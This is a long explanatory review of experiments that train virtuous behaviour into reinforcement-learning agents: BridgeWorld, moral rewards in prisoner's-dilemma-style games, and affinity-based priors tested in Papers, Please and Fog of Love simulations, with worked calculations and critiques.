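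One possible reason is that copying made selfish agents less honest. It could hardly have made them much less helpful, since they soon learn to refuse most requests anyway. The selfish e-type neither rewards nor punishes lying, but agents copy all three virtues together, so lying could spread through the population just because one liar had refused a lot of beggars.

In a population of liars, an agent that guesses the wrong island on the first day gets a false answer on each of the next three. Only the quarter of agents that guess right on the first day would find food, and they would find it on all four days. The average would therefore be one day with food out of four, compared with almost two for agents that never asked anyone. This would also help to explain why the selfish runs with exemplars varied so much, since some populations would happen to copy an honest agent rather than a liar.

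Exemplars can also mislead praise/blame agents. A reckless agent that survives several rescues collects a lot of praise, so others copy it. Equally reckless agents that drowned are no longer there as a warning. Human learners face the same bias when they hear about daring mainly from survivors, although they can also remember the people who died.

### Practice or inheritance?

Stenseke concludes from these results that his agents learn to tackle cooperation problems while showing core features of virtue ethics, including moral character and learning from experience. The death rates support part of this, because the same world with different rewards produced different behaviour. They don't show how much of the difference came from agents changing through their own practice.

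The population turned over about 90 times in the best condition and more than 200 times in the worst, and most new agents inherited what their parents had learned. The baseline shows that selection also changed the population. An agent on a bridge never dies from refusing to help, so selection always favours less courage, however many others drown as a result. Presumably the mutants, whose courage averages 0, kept the baseline population's courage from reaching −1.

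The rules also give agents very little practice at rescuing. Once everyone is reckless, the first agent the program selects always jumps in, so with ten falls a day among 100 agents, each agent attempts a rescue about once every ten days. The praise/blame agents lived about nine days, so they would have averaged less than one attempt in a lifetime, and half of all attempts would have killed the rescuer. Most agents in such a population would never have rescued anyone, and their courage would have come mainly from their parents.

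Agents get much more practice at refusing. In a population of cowards, everyone on the bridge faces a choice each time someone falls, so an agent refuses more than twice a day. With the selfish e-type and a learning rate of 0.1, an agent's courage could drop from 0 to −1 in about four days, which is quick enough to count as learning within one life. In a praise/blame population, agents also learn a lot from early refusals, but the blame that follows should make them braver. Much of their courage would therefore come from being punished for cowardly acts, whereas Aristotle thought people became brave by doing brave acts.

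Generosity is a better case for habituation. Each agent begs from at most one other per day, so an agent hears from at most one beggar a day on average. Over nine days, the average agent's own gifts and refusals could change its generosity by as much as 0.9.

Comparing the learning conditions with the baseline doesn't separate practice from inheritance, because switching learning off also stops parents from passing on what they have learned. A better comparison would keep learning but give every new agent random virtues. If the death rate still fell, practice within a single life would be the likely cause. Recording each agent's virtues at birth and at death would also show directly how much individuals changed.

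### Where the moderation came from

The selfish/selfless agents did best, and their death rate limits how extreme their courage can have been. If none of them starved, all 9.2 deaths a day came from falls, and setting $0.75 + c^2/4$ equal to 0.92 puts the typical courage of the boldest agent on a bridge about 0.83 above or below 0. If they starved about as often as the praise/blame agents seem to have done, that distance would be about 0.5. In both cases, these agents were less extreme than fully reckless or fully cowardly ones.

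The published paper doesn't define the agents' reward, so it's unclear whether they discovered this moderation for themselves. An individual agent in BridgeWorld can hardly learn caution from its own rescues, because it survives only the successful ones. If it learned only from the number of lives it saved, it would find that attempts always turned out well and that refusals sometimes let someone die, so it would become reckless.

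The moderation must have come from something else. If the reward depended on the stream level, Stenseke specified the mean in advance and the agents learned to match it. The reward could instead have encouraged courage while selection limited it, because bold agents died sooner. In either case, the agents would not have learned from experience which rescues were worth the risk. The reward could also have let agents learn from rescues they watched, but the only such learning described in the experiment's rules is copying exemplars.

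The environment determined which level of courage was best, whatever the reward was. If the water became more dangerous, so that the program drew the random number that decides a rescue from −1 to 0 instead of from −1 to +1, a rescue would be worth attempting only at stream levels below −0.5. The best courage would then be −0.5, and agents with that courage would lose 0.875 lives per fall. Agents that kept their old courage of 0 would lose 1 life per fall, the same as complete cowards.

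A person with practical wisdom would notice that the water had changed and hold back. The simulated agent compares its courage with the stream level, so it responds to differences between streams, but it cannot detect from this comparison that the same level has become more dangerous. It would need new training, and its own successful rescues would again give it no reason to be careful.

### What the runs left out

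Stenseke built BridgeWorld partly because a successful group needs a way to suppress exploiters. He points out that freeloaders would exploit selfless agents in a mixed population. But he gave all agents in each run the same e-type, so the experiments did not test how a virtuous population copes with freeloaders.

The drowning rules suggest that it would struggle. In a fully reckless population, an agent has a 5% chance each day of falling in and drowning, and another 5% chance of dying in a failed rescue. A freeloader that never attempts a rescue faces only the first risk, so it is half as likely to drown. It can eat other agents' food without giving any away. Since surviving agents have more chances to become parents, its selfishness would tend to spread unless praise and blame changed it first. If the freeloader had a selfish e-type, blame wouldn't affect it.

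The rewards also stayed the same throughout each run. Stenseke didn't test, for example, whether agents would go on sharing food if the praise stopped after 500 days, so the results can't show whether the virtues were firm in Aristotle's sense.

He also used only one set of parameters, and the ranking of the e-types may depend on it. If agents fell in 1% of the time instead of 10%, there would be about one fall a day. The difference between the best and worst courage would then shrink from 0.5 to 0.05 on his scale. Recklessness would hardly matter, and the praise/blame agents might do as well as the selfish/selfless ones.

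Stenseke writes in his thesis that working on this experiment also taught him that apparently minor details, such as the learning rate and the timing of updates, can decide whether a system works well or fails completely. He had once hoped to develop a benchmark for moral machines, but came to think that a machine built for one environment can't be compared with one built for another. This is a good reason not to treat 1.803 as a measure of how virtuous the agents were.

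### Limits that Stenseke acknowledges

Stenseke points out that the agents can't see the death rate, and designers of real systems may not have any such measure for a whole society. He also calls it a seemingly crude utilitarian measure that could lead researchers to ignore equality, freedom, respect and justice. For example, two populations could have the same death rate even if everyone went hungry equally often in one and only the same few agents went hungry in the other. He suggests that people should evaluate some machines. For instance, the people who talk to a robot can best judge its politeness.

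Other limits concern the model. It needs accurate links between situations, virtues, acts and outcomes, which Stenseke expects to be much harder to establish outside a simulation. It also assumes that a virtue can be represented as a mean between two extremes and that moral goods can be expressed in numbers. BridgeWorld avoids conflicts between virtues by linking each kind of request to only one virtue. A call for help tests only courage, so no agent has to choose between saving a swimmer and keeping a promise to bring food home. Events also happen one at a time and in a fixed order, whereas in real life they overlap.

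Stenseke's deepest reservation is that BridgeWorld treats morality as a solution to the problem of cooperation among self-interested agents. He says this explanation has critical limitations. It leaves out psychological capacities such as empathy, and cultural norms involving guilt, shame or justice. Because survival is the test in BridgeWorld, the simulation favours traits that keep the population alive.

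Stenseke suggests that future work put virtuous agents into simpler games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where researchers could compare their behaviour with classical results from game theory. He warns that this won't be straightforward, because game theorists usually analyse fixed strategies and his agents act from dispositions that can change. He proposes looking for "evolutionary stable virtues", which would persist in a population under selection.

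## Experiments that reward virtues directly in social dilemmas

Stenseke gave all the agents in a run the same goal, so BridgeWorld could not show what happens when a generous agent meets a selfish one. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) studies such meetings in a much simpler world, where two agents play the same game 10,000 times. Each agent learns from an intrinsic reward, which the designer builds into the agent and which can differ from the points it wins. One agent's reward might measure how equal the two scores are, while its partner's reward is the partner's own score.

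### One learning rule for every moral theory

The agents play three games. In each one, both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 1 for the cooperator, 4 for the defector | 2 each |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 each | 2 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 1 each |
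| Stag hunt | 5 each | 1 for the cooperator, 4 for the defector | 2 each |

The prisoner's dilemma works as before, with slightly different payoffs. The volunteer's dilemma tempts each player to let the other do the work, but if neither volunteers, both get the worst result. In the stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other is safer going after a hare alone.

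An agent sees only what both players did in the previous round, so it can be in four possible states. With two possible actions in each state, it learns eight estimates. These all start at 0, and the agent updates them by Q-learning, the rule by which the agent in the earlier example learned to return purses. The learning rate is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent's moves are all random at first, and the share of random moves falls steadily, reaching zero in the last round.

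Tennant and colleagues change only the reward $r$ in the rule from one moral theory to another. In the table below, $R_M$ is the number of points the agent wins in a round and $R_O$ is the number its opponent wins. The last two columns give the rewards for one round of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player cooperates and gets 1 point while the other defects and gets 4. In this example, both players cooperated in the previous round, which matters only for the deontological agent.

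| Agent | Reward | If it cooperated | If it defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $R_M$ | 1 | 4 |
| Utilitarian | $R_M + R_O$ | 5 | 5 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Virtue-equality | $1 - \dfrac{\lvert R_M - R_O \rvert}{R_M + R_O}$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Virtue-mixed | $\beta \times$ equality, plus $(1-\beta)$ for cooperating | 0.7 | 0.2 |

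The equality score is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$ for both players. The mixed agent's reward combines equality and kindness, with the kindness bonus scaled down from 5 to 1 so both parts have the same range. With the weight $\beta$ at 0.5, the agent gets $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.7$ for cooperating and $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ for defecting.

Suppose this is the first round an agent learns from, so all its estimates are still 0. Q-learning then adds 0.01 times the reward to its estimate for the act it chose. The kind agent's and the utilitarian agent's estimates for cooperating both rise to 0.05, although the two theories give different reasons for cooperating. If the agents had defected instead, the utilitarian agent's estimate for defecting would have risen to 0.05, while the kind agent's would have stayed at 0.

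In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian reward is one point higher for cooperating than for defecting, and the kindness reward is five points higher, whatever the partner does. The equality reward in effect favors making the same move as the partner. If both players defect, they get 2 points each, and because this split is perfectly equal, the equality agent scores 1, the same as for mutual cooperation.

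### Who cooperates with whom

Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing 100 times in each game and recorded what the two agents did in the final round. The table groups the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents as "cooperative" because they behaved so similarly. "Exploits" means one agent defects while the other cooperates.

| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
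|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents | Both cooperate in 100% of runs | Both cooperate in 100% | Both cooperate in 100% |
| Selfish and cooperative | Selfish agent exploits in 100% | Selfish agent exploits in 56–57% | Selfish agent exploits in up to 43% |
| Two selfish agents | Both defect in 100% | Both cooperate in 21% | Both defect in 36% |
| Selfish and equality | Both defect in 100% | Both cooperate in 34% | Both cooperate in 45% and defect in 42% |
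| Two equality agents | Both defect in 50% | Both defect in 40% | Both defect in 48% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the kind agent keeps cooperating with a selfish partner to the end, getting 1 point a round while its partner gets 4. More practice would not help, because the agent's own points don't count toward its reward. It receives a reward of 5 for each of these rounds, the same as it would with a friendly partner, so nothing in its experience indicates that anything has gone wrong.

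The deontological agent also cooperated with selfish partners in every run, which is harder to explain. Its rule penalises defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, but after a partner defects, cooperating and defecting both earn 0. The agent's estimates for both acts also stay at exactly 0, so it learns no reason to prefer either. Against a simple opponent programmed always to defect, it defected in half the runs. The difference may come from how the program breaks ties, which would mean that the agent's forgiveness was a side effect of the code and not something it learned.

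Selfish agents look much better in the volunteer's dilemma and the stag hunt, but this may be partly due to chance. When training starts, the partner cooperates at random half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent then averages 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it leans toward defection from the start. In the other two games, it averages 3 points either way, so its early rewards favor neither action, and it eventually cooperates with cooperative partners in roughly half the runs. In the stag hunt, exploiting a cooperative partner is a bad habit even by the selfish agent's own standard, because it gets 4 points when it could have had 5 by cooperating.

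The selfish agent also defected in every run of the prisoner's dilemma against a fixed opponent that copied the agent's last move. With these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation with such an opponent earns a discounted total of 30, while steady defection earns 22. It's unclear why the agent missed the better policy, but the result is a reason not to treat its behaviour as the best a selfish agent can do.

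### What the pairs earned

Tennant and colleagues measured the points each pair earned together, how equally the two agents shared them, and how much the poorer one got. Pairs of any two cooperative agents did best on all three measures in every game. The utilitarian agent, whose reward is the joint total, didn't raise that total any more than the deontological, kind or mixed agents did.

The joint total can hide exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish agents that always defect earn 2 points each per round, for a total of 4. If a kind agent replaces one of them, the total rises to 5, but the remaining selfish agent gets 4 of those points and the kind agent gets 1, less than the agent it replaced earned.

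The equality agent produced less equality than the other agents with moral rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, it exploited cooperative partners in 15–20% of runs, although its reward was 1 for cooperating with them and 0.4 for exploiting them. Tennant and colleagues found that it hadn't finished learning, and it learned to cooperate when they extended training to 50,000 rounds. But longer training doesn't change the reward, which is just as high when both agents defect as when both cooperate.

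The mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kind agent, and selfish partners exploited it just as often. Adding equality didn't protect it because equal weights don't give the two virtues equal influence. If the partner defects, defecting in return raises the equality score from 0.4 to 1, which adds 0.3 to the reward at a weight of 0.5, but it also loses the kindness bonus, which takes away 0.5.

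On these figures, retaliation should become the more rewarding choice once the weight on equality passes 0.625. In the experiments, the mixed agent became defensive only above about 0.8, perhaps because its partner's early random cooperation had already taught it to cooperate. Above that weight it behaved like a pure equality agent, so changing the weight mostly switched it between cooperative and defensive behaviour. A person with both virtues could be kind to most people and firm with a cheat. To do the same, this agent would need a reward that distinguishes cheats from other partners.

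### When agents can choose their partners

The kind agents in these games couldn't refuse to play with an exploiter, as people often can. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let agents choose their partners. Earlier research had found that this choice can produce cooperation even among purely selfish agents, because everyone wants a cooperative partner and so everyone benefits from looking cooperative.

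The study has nine types of agent. Five are the selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents from 2023. The other four have the opposite moral rewards:

- The anti-utilitarian agent tries to make the joint total as small as possible.
- The malicious deontological agent gets 5 for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.
- The "Virtue-Inequality" agent's reward rises as the two payoffs become more unequal.
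- The "Virtue-Aggression" agent gets 5 for every defection.

Each of the nine populations has 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. In every episode, each agent sees every other agent's last move, picks a partner and plays a round of the prisoner's dilemma with it. The payoffs differ slightly from those in the earlier study: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. Each agent learns with two small neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for choosing moves. Tennant and colleagues ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

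In the population where they were the majority, the deontological agents learned to cooperate almost always, but they mostly chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents as partners. These partners defected against them every time. Exploiters did especially well in this population, and the deontological agents earned fewer points than any other type.

Tennant and colleagues explain this by the agents' reward. A deontological agent is penalized only for defecting against a cooperator, so its safest partner is one who has just defected, since neither move against that partner is penalized. Agents make a random move 5% of the time, and half of those moves are defections, so however firmly a deontological agent has learned to cooperate, it receives an average penalty of $0.025 \times 5 = 0.125$ per game with a cooperative partner.

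In the 2023 games, the deontological and kind agents both cooperated every time with each other and with a selfish partner, so their behavior in those games did not distinguish them. Partner selection showed that the deontological agent had learned to avoid breaking its rule, even if that meant seeking out partners who would exploit it. The kindness reward creates no such incentive because it is 5 for cooperating with anyone.

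Selfish agents chose partners more predictably. In the population where they were the majority, they often picked utilitarian and inequality agents, as well as deontological and kind agents, who were easy to exploit. Most other types picked selfish agents about as often as anyone else, so exploiting others didn't make selfish agents unpopular. The exceptions were aggressive agents and malicious deontological agents. Malicious agents learned to avoid selfish partners because their reward depends on betraying a cooperative partner. For the same reason, deontological and kind agents were popular in the population where malicious agents were the majority.

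A reputation for cooperating often attracted exploiters. Among purely selfish agents, such a reputation gives an agent a reason to cooperate because it brings more partners. In this experiment, the kind and deontological agents would have cooperated anyway, and being chosen by exploiters only lowered their scores.

### How the company changes the agents

Where utilitarian or kind agents were the majority, about 70% of moves were cooperative by the end, the highest level in any population. The kind majority cooperated a lot early on, but the population's cooperation rate then fell to about 60% around episode 9,000 before recovering. The kind agents themselves defected increasingly often for a time, which is surprising because they were rewarded only for cooperating. Tennant and colleagues link this to a period when defecting made an agent more likely to be picked. Once many of the others had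 learned to avoid defectors, the kind agents settled on almost full cooperation.

The population with a deontological majority reached only about 60% cooperation because of the partners its majority chose. Cooperation was lowest where most agents were anti-utilitarian, since they aim for the smallest joint payoff and mutual defection produces it.

Most types of agent ended up cooperating at a similar rate whatever population they were in. For example, a kind agent became cooperative even among aggressive ones. The exceptions were the equality and inequality agents, which defected more when surrounded by defectors, as one would expect from a reward for matching one's partner. Where equality agents were the majority, they cooperated only about 40% of the time, and equal results came from mutual defection as often as from mutual cooperation. Even there, the average equality score never rose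 above 0.7.

Selfish agents defected almost all the time in most populations. They cooperated most among equality agents, at close to 40%, about the same rate as the equality agents themselves. They also cooperated more among utilitarians at first, but their rate fell to 10% in the second half of training. Tennant and colleagues conclude that equality agents can steer selfish ones toward cooperation. A plausible reason is that an equality agent tries to match its partner, so a selfish agent that defects may soon face defection in return, whereas a utilitarian keeps cooperating whatever its partner does. If so, the selfish agent's behavior changed because its incentives did, much as Aristotle thought most people behave better when they fear punishment.

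### Why call these rewards virtues?

Tennant and colleagues call an agent's ethics virtue-based when its moral standard is internal, such as fairness or care, and duty-based when the standard comes from society's norms. They add that virtues can concern consequences, as equality does, or norms, as kindness does. They built the mixed agent because a person usually has several virtues, and different people may weigh them differently. They also acknowledge that their agents implement "very simplified forms of ethical systems".

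Both studies simplify deliberately, and neither claims to reproduce how people acquire a virtue. In *liza tennant*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, Tennant describes her work as putting ideas from moral philosophy and psychology into learning agents, including language models.

However, the formulas don't contain the distinction between internal and external. The designer wrote all the moral rewards and put them inside the agent. An agent with the kindness reward gets 5 for cooperating whether we say that it has a kind nature or that its society imposes a strict duty to cooperate. We could also describe the deontological agent as having the virtue of loyalty, since its only fault would be to turn on someone who has just helped it.

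One of the new agents in the 2024 study by Tennant and colleagues is called "Virtue-Aggression". It has the same formula as the kindness agent, except that it rewards defecting. Aristotle would have called this a vice, and Tennant and colleagues themselves describe the agent as anti-social. They use "virtue" to mean only that the standard is internal, so the word can apply to bad traits as well as good ones. That usage is consistent, but most people take a virtue to be a good trait.

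The kindness reward comes closest to habituation, because the agent earns it by doing kind acts. It also avoids Stenseke's problem of treating living well as a separate payoff that virtuous acts produce. Someone still has to decide beforehand which acts are kind, but that is easy here because there are only two acts, and in all three games cooperating always gives the partner more points than defecting.

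But the reward doesn't depend on Aristotle's requirements of knowledge, choice and firm character. In the first rounds of training, the agent moves at random, and about half of its moves still earn the full 5 points.

The equality reward is also flawed because it depends partly on the other player. An agent that cooperates with a cheat scores 0.4, and so does the cheat, while two agents that cheat each other score 1 each. This is a reasonable measure of how evenly two people are doing, but as a measure of justice it ranks two people who rob each other of the same amount above an honest person and a thief, and gives the honest person and the thief the same score.

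A defender could reply, as with the wallet agent, that a reward can help form a character without referring to one, so we should judge the policy the agent learns. The kind agent does fairly well on this test. By the end of training it cooperated with every type of partner, and it became cooperative in every mixed population. The equality agent does worse, because what it learned depended on which agents it played with.

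The kind agent's policy is also very simple. The 2023 agent could see whether its partner had just cooperated or defected, and it learned to cooperate in either case. It had no way to give a struggling partner more help than a prosperous one, and no experience that could have taught it when helping would do harm. Its steadiness is also less impressive than a person's steady character, because it received its 5 points for every cooperative act until training ended.

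## Experiments that pull an agent's policy toward a virtuous pattern

Tennant and colleagues trained an agent to be kind by rewarding it for every kind act. A designer can also leave the rewards unchanged and shape the policy directly. In affinity-based reinforcement learning, the designer specifies how often the agent should choose each act, a pattern called a *prior*, and training penalises the agent when its own probabilities depart from it. If the prior describes how an honest person acts, the agent should come to act more like one.

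### A penalty for leaving the pattern

The method comes from the University of Agder in Norway, and at first it had nothing to do with ethics. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, wanted to choose an agent's habits in advance, so that nobody would have to study a trained neural network to find out what it had learned. They gave the agent this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] - \lambda L, \qquad L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\pi_\theta(a_j) - \pi_0(a_j)\right]^2$$

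The first term is the expected reward. In the second, $M$ is the number of acts, $\pi_\theta(a_j)$ is the probability of act $a_j$ under the agent's policy, and $\pi_0(a_j)$ is its probability under the prior. $L$ is the mean squared distance between the policy and the prior, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that distance. When $\lambda$ is 0, the agent is an ordinary reward learner.

Maree and Omlin tested this on a six-by-six grid where an agent could turn left, go straight or turn right. They set the prior at 0 for left, 0.6 for straight and 0.4 for right, with $\lambda = 2$, on the premise that right turns are safer in traffic. The trained agent reached a destination on its left by making a series of right turns. A second agent with the opposite prior learned to avoid right turns in the same grid. The prior was the same in every state, which they consider an advantage because non-experts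 can understand a prior like this.

Maree (2023), in *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to investment advice. He trained five agents to maximise profit, each with a prior that matched one of the "Big Five" personality traits, and then blended them to suit individual customers. He describes the resulting strategies as "partially decoupled from reward functions". In his view, this decoupling avoids both the difficulty of reward shaping and the problem of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designer never intended.

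### What a bribe does to an honest prior

An invented example with only one choice shows how far the decoupling goes. An official can be honest, which pays 0, or take a bribe, which pays 1. The prior is 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for the bribe. Let $p$ be the probability that the official is honest. The two acts are equally far from their priors, so $L$ comes to $(p - 0.9)^2$ and the objective is

$$J(p) = (1 - p) - \lambda(p - 0.9)^2$$

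Setting the slope to zero gives the best honesty rate:

$$p^* = 0.9 - \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

If the bribe pays $b$ instead of 1, the last term becomes $b/(2\lambda)$, and $p^*$ is 0 whenever the formula gives a negative value.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Value of the bribe | Best honesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 |

An official with $\lambda = 5$ becomes steadily less honest as bribes grow, and takes every bribe once they are worth 9. This happens only if training continues after the bribes go up. With learning switched off, the official stays at 0.8 for the same reason that the purse-returning agent kept returning purses.

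The penalty differs from a reward for honest acts. A reward of 5 for each honest act would make the official refuse every bribe worth less than 5 and take every bribe worth more. With the penalty, the official becomes less honest gradually as the bribe's value rises. Even when the bribe is worth nothing, the best honesty rate is 0.9, so the official takes one bribe in ten because the prior includes taking some bribes.

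### The proposal to train virtues in games

In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, including Maree and Omlin, proposed using the method for virtues. Like Berberich and Diepold, they thought reinforcement learning suited virtue ethics, but they worried that an agent driven entirely by reward would really be a consequentialist. They thought the agent needed a motivation besides the reward function, and that the prior could provide it.

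Vishwanath and colleagues wanted to train such agents in role-playing games. Their main example was *Papers, Please*, in which the player checks documents at the border of the fictitious country of Arstotzka. Correct decisions earn a salary, which pays for rent, food and heating, and the player's family falls ill if money runs short. Some entrants offer bribes. In many games the developer scripts each moral dilemma, but here the dilemmas build up from dozens of routine decisions, so a player may not see at first what is at stake. They argued that such a game would give an agent repeated practice in everyday conflicts and would be hard for the agent to exploit.

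In the simplified version, the agent moves between an office, a restaurant and a home. It can allow or deny entry, accept or reject a bribe, and decide whether to feed its family and keep them warm. Honesty applies to the bribes and compassion to the family. The suggested prior favours honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5%.

Such a fixed ratio has little to do with practical wisdom, which they describe as knowing how far to exercise a virtue in a given situation. They therefore also suggest priors that depend on the state. For example, the agent might consider bravery 50% of the time when a relative is sick, and more often when a relative is dying.

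For these priors they proposed a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities by their ratios. The choice matters more than it may seem. In the bribery example, the best honesty rate would become

$$p^* = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{b/\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda = 5$ and a bribe of 9, this gives about 0.6 instead of 0. If the prior gave bribery a probability of exactly 0, any chance of taking a bribe would make the penalty infinite, so no bribe could outweigh it. Aristotle thought some acts, such as theft, are wrong in any degree. This version could represent that, unlike the squared distance, whose penalty always has a finite maximum. The later experiment with state-dependent priors nevertheless used the squared distance.

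### The *Papers, Please* experiment

Vishwanath and Omlin first tried the idea in a 2024 study, which they describe in *Fog of Love* (2026). Their agent played an immigration officer who earned a salary for processing entrants correctly and lost money for mistakes. When the day ended, it chose between feeding its family and heating the home. Taking bribes made it easier to afford both. The prior favoured refusing bribes and feeding the family whenever possible.

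Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, report that the agent chose the honest act more often as $\lambda$ increased, and that with a large $\lambda$ the frequency of honest acts approached the frequency in the prior. The prior influenced behaviour at every probability of arrest they tested.

This matches the formula for the one-choice case, since $1/(2\lambda)$ shrinks toward 0 as $\lambda$ grows. The experiment therefore shows that the training worked in a game with chance events, which wasn't guaranteed. But the designer defined honest conduct before training began, and the agent's success meant matching that definition.

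The formula also suggests how the risk of arrest affects honesty. Suppose a bribe is worth 1, arrest carries a penalty of 5, and $\lambda = 5$. With a 10% chance of arrest, a bribe is worth 0.5 on average and the best honesty rate is 0.85. With a 30% chance, it is worth −0.5 and the rate rises to 0.95, so the official is more honest where the police are better. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the difference without removing it. At $\lambda = 50$, the two rates would be 0.895 and 0.905.

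Ghasemi and Crowley call the study a major step but criticise it on several grounds. It had one agent in a very simple world, and the arrest probabilities were fixed from outside, so nobody could react to the agent's character. The results depended on the combination of $\lambda$ and prior. The study also did not report the trade-offs between virtues, such as how much compassion the agent loses as it becomes more honest. Vishwanath and Omlin likewise acknowledge that the game included only one moral dilemma and allowed few acts.

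### Fog of Love

*Fog of Love* is a board game about two people in a relationship, each with private goals for their own character. For their 2026 experiment, Vishwanath and Omlin turned it into a simulation with six traits, which they call virtues: discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. Each player gets random trait goals, and both must also reach 30 points of satisfaction with the relationship.

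An episode has 100 scenes. In each scene, both players choose one of three options at the same time. An option can raise or lower satisfaction and several traits. Satisfaction also depends on whether the players chose the same option, and matching usually raises it. The players can see each other's current traits but not each other's goals. An agent receives a reward of 1 when its option moves a trait toward its goal and −1 when the option moves the trait away.

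In one example, player 1 wants to reach a sincerity of +5 and a gentleness of −3, while player 2 wants a curiosity of +4 and a sincerity of −4. Player 1 picks an option that makes them less gentle, player 2 picks one that makes them more curious, and each earns a reward of 1. Because they chose differently, both also lose 3 points of satisfaction. The example implies that the reward leaves out this loss. If so, an agent could earn plenty of reward while the relationship failed.

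That is roughly what happened to the baseline agents, which learned by a standard multi-agent method without a prior. They reached 39% of their goals overall, meeting individual trait goals a little over half the time but the satisfaction goal in only 8% of cases. For comparison, an agent that started at 0 and chose at random would reach a goal of +4 about a third of the time if each option changed a trait by −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability.

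Vishwanath and Omlin then added two kinds of prior. A *global* affinity favours the same option number in every scene, for example option 1 with a probability of 0.6 and the others with 0.2 each. The option numbers have no moral content, since the options are random. A *localised* affinity depends on the state. If the agent has not yet reached its goal for a chosen trait, a short program checks the three options and favours the first one that moves the trait toward that goal.

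Suppose the program favours option 2, so the prior is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the agent's current probabilities are (0.32, 0.05, 0.63). The squared differences are 0.0144, 0.3025 and 0.1849, and their mean is about 0.167. With $\lambda = 5$, which they used for the trait goals, the penalty is 0.84, a little less than the reward for one good choice. (One of their formulas omits the square, surely a misprint, because the plain differences between two sets of probabilities always add up to 0.)

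The table gives averages, with a range where several pairings were tested. The goal error is the agents' total shortfall on the goals they missed, and the test score is the average reward.

| Agents | Goals reached | Success on favoured goals | Goal error | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no prior | 39% | – | 78 | 30 |
| Equal prior for all three options | 57% | – | 26 | 35 |
| Priors favour different option numbers | 36–49% | – | 34–49 | 38–45 |
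| Priors favour the same option number | 52–69% | – | 16–25 | 15–32 |
| Localised, one trait each | 58–63% | 98–99% | 30–60 | 31–35 |
| Localised, satisfaction | 65% | 95% | 13 | −8 |

### How much the localised affinities added

The clearest effect is on the favoured trait. Agents reached its goal 98 or 99% of the time, compared with a little over 50% for the same traits in the baseline, and earned slightly more reward. Vishwanath and Omlin consider this their most significant result because the agents excelled at a chosen trait in a complex, random environment without elaborate reward design.

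The content of the prior makes the size of the effect less surprising. If option values are equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1, at least one of three options moves a given trait the right way in about 70% of scenes. The program that sets the prior finds such an option and favors it. A script that always followed the prior, without learning, would get about 70 chances per episode to step toward the goal, and the trait goals that Vishwanath and Omlin give as examples all lie between −7 and +7. Unlike such a script, the agent learned this rule as part of its policy while still responding to rewards.

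Overall success probably also improved because the priors discouraged extreme policies, whichever traits they favoured. An equal prior, which favours no trait or option, raised success from 39% to 57%, almost as high as the localised affinities did. Vishwanath and Omlin compare it with ordinary regularisation, a family of techniques that keep a learner from fitting its data too closely. Discouraging extreme policies could therefore account for most of the gain over the baseline.

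Priors that favoured the same option number for both players did better still, because matching raises satisfaction. Two agents independently following a 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 prior would match in 44% of scenes if they favoured the same option and in 28% if they favoured different ones. This extra gain comes from coordination, as when two drivers both keep to the right.

Vishwanath and Omlin do not report how much results varied from run to run, but one pair of conditions gives a rough indication. They gave one player affinities for all six traits and the other none, then swapped the roles. The players follow the same rules, so the swap should make little difference. But when player 2 had the affinities, it reached 86% of its favoured goals with a goal error of 34, and when player 1 had them, it reached 98% with a goal error of 58. Vishwanath and Omlin suggest that the 86% reflects conflicts between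 traits, since one option can help one trait and harm another, but player 1 faced the same conflicts and still reached 98%. With seven trials per condition, chance could explain much of the gap, so smaller differences in the results deserve little weight. The gain from about 50% to 99% on single traits is far too large to attribute to chance.

### Making the agents cooperate

With an affinity for satisfaction, the agents reached the satisfaction goal 95% of the time, compared with 8% without it. Their success rate on trait goals hardly changed (53% compared with 52%), but their average reward fell from about 30 to −8. Vishwanath and Omlin interpret this as a preference for the relationship over reward.

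To get this result they had to raise $\lambda$ from 5 to 1,000. In the bribery example, with a weight of 1,000, a bribe of 1 would move an official only from a prior of 0.9 to 0.8995. At that weight the reward has almost no effect, and the agent mostly follows the prior. They also varied $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 100,000, and the satisfaction rate approached 100% at the top of the range while the test score steadily fell. Overall success peaked at both 0.1 and 1,000, so a designer could not have found the best setting just by raising the weight. Ghasemi and Crowley's complaint about sensitivity to $\lambda$ therefore applies to the new experiment too, although their complaint about using a single agent does not.

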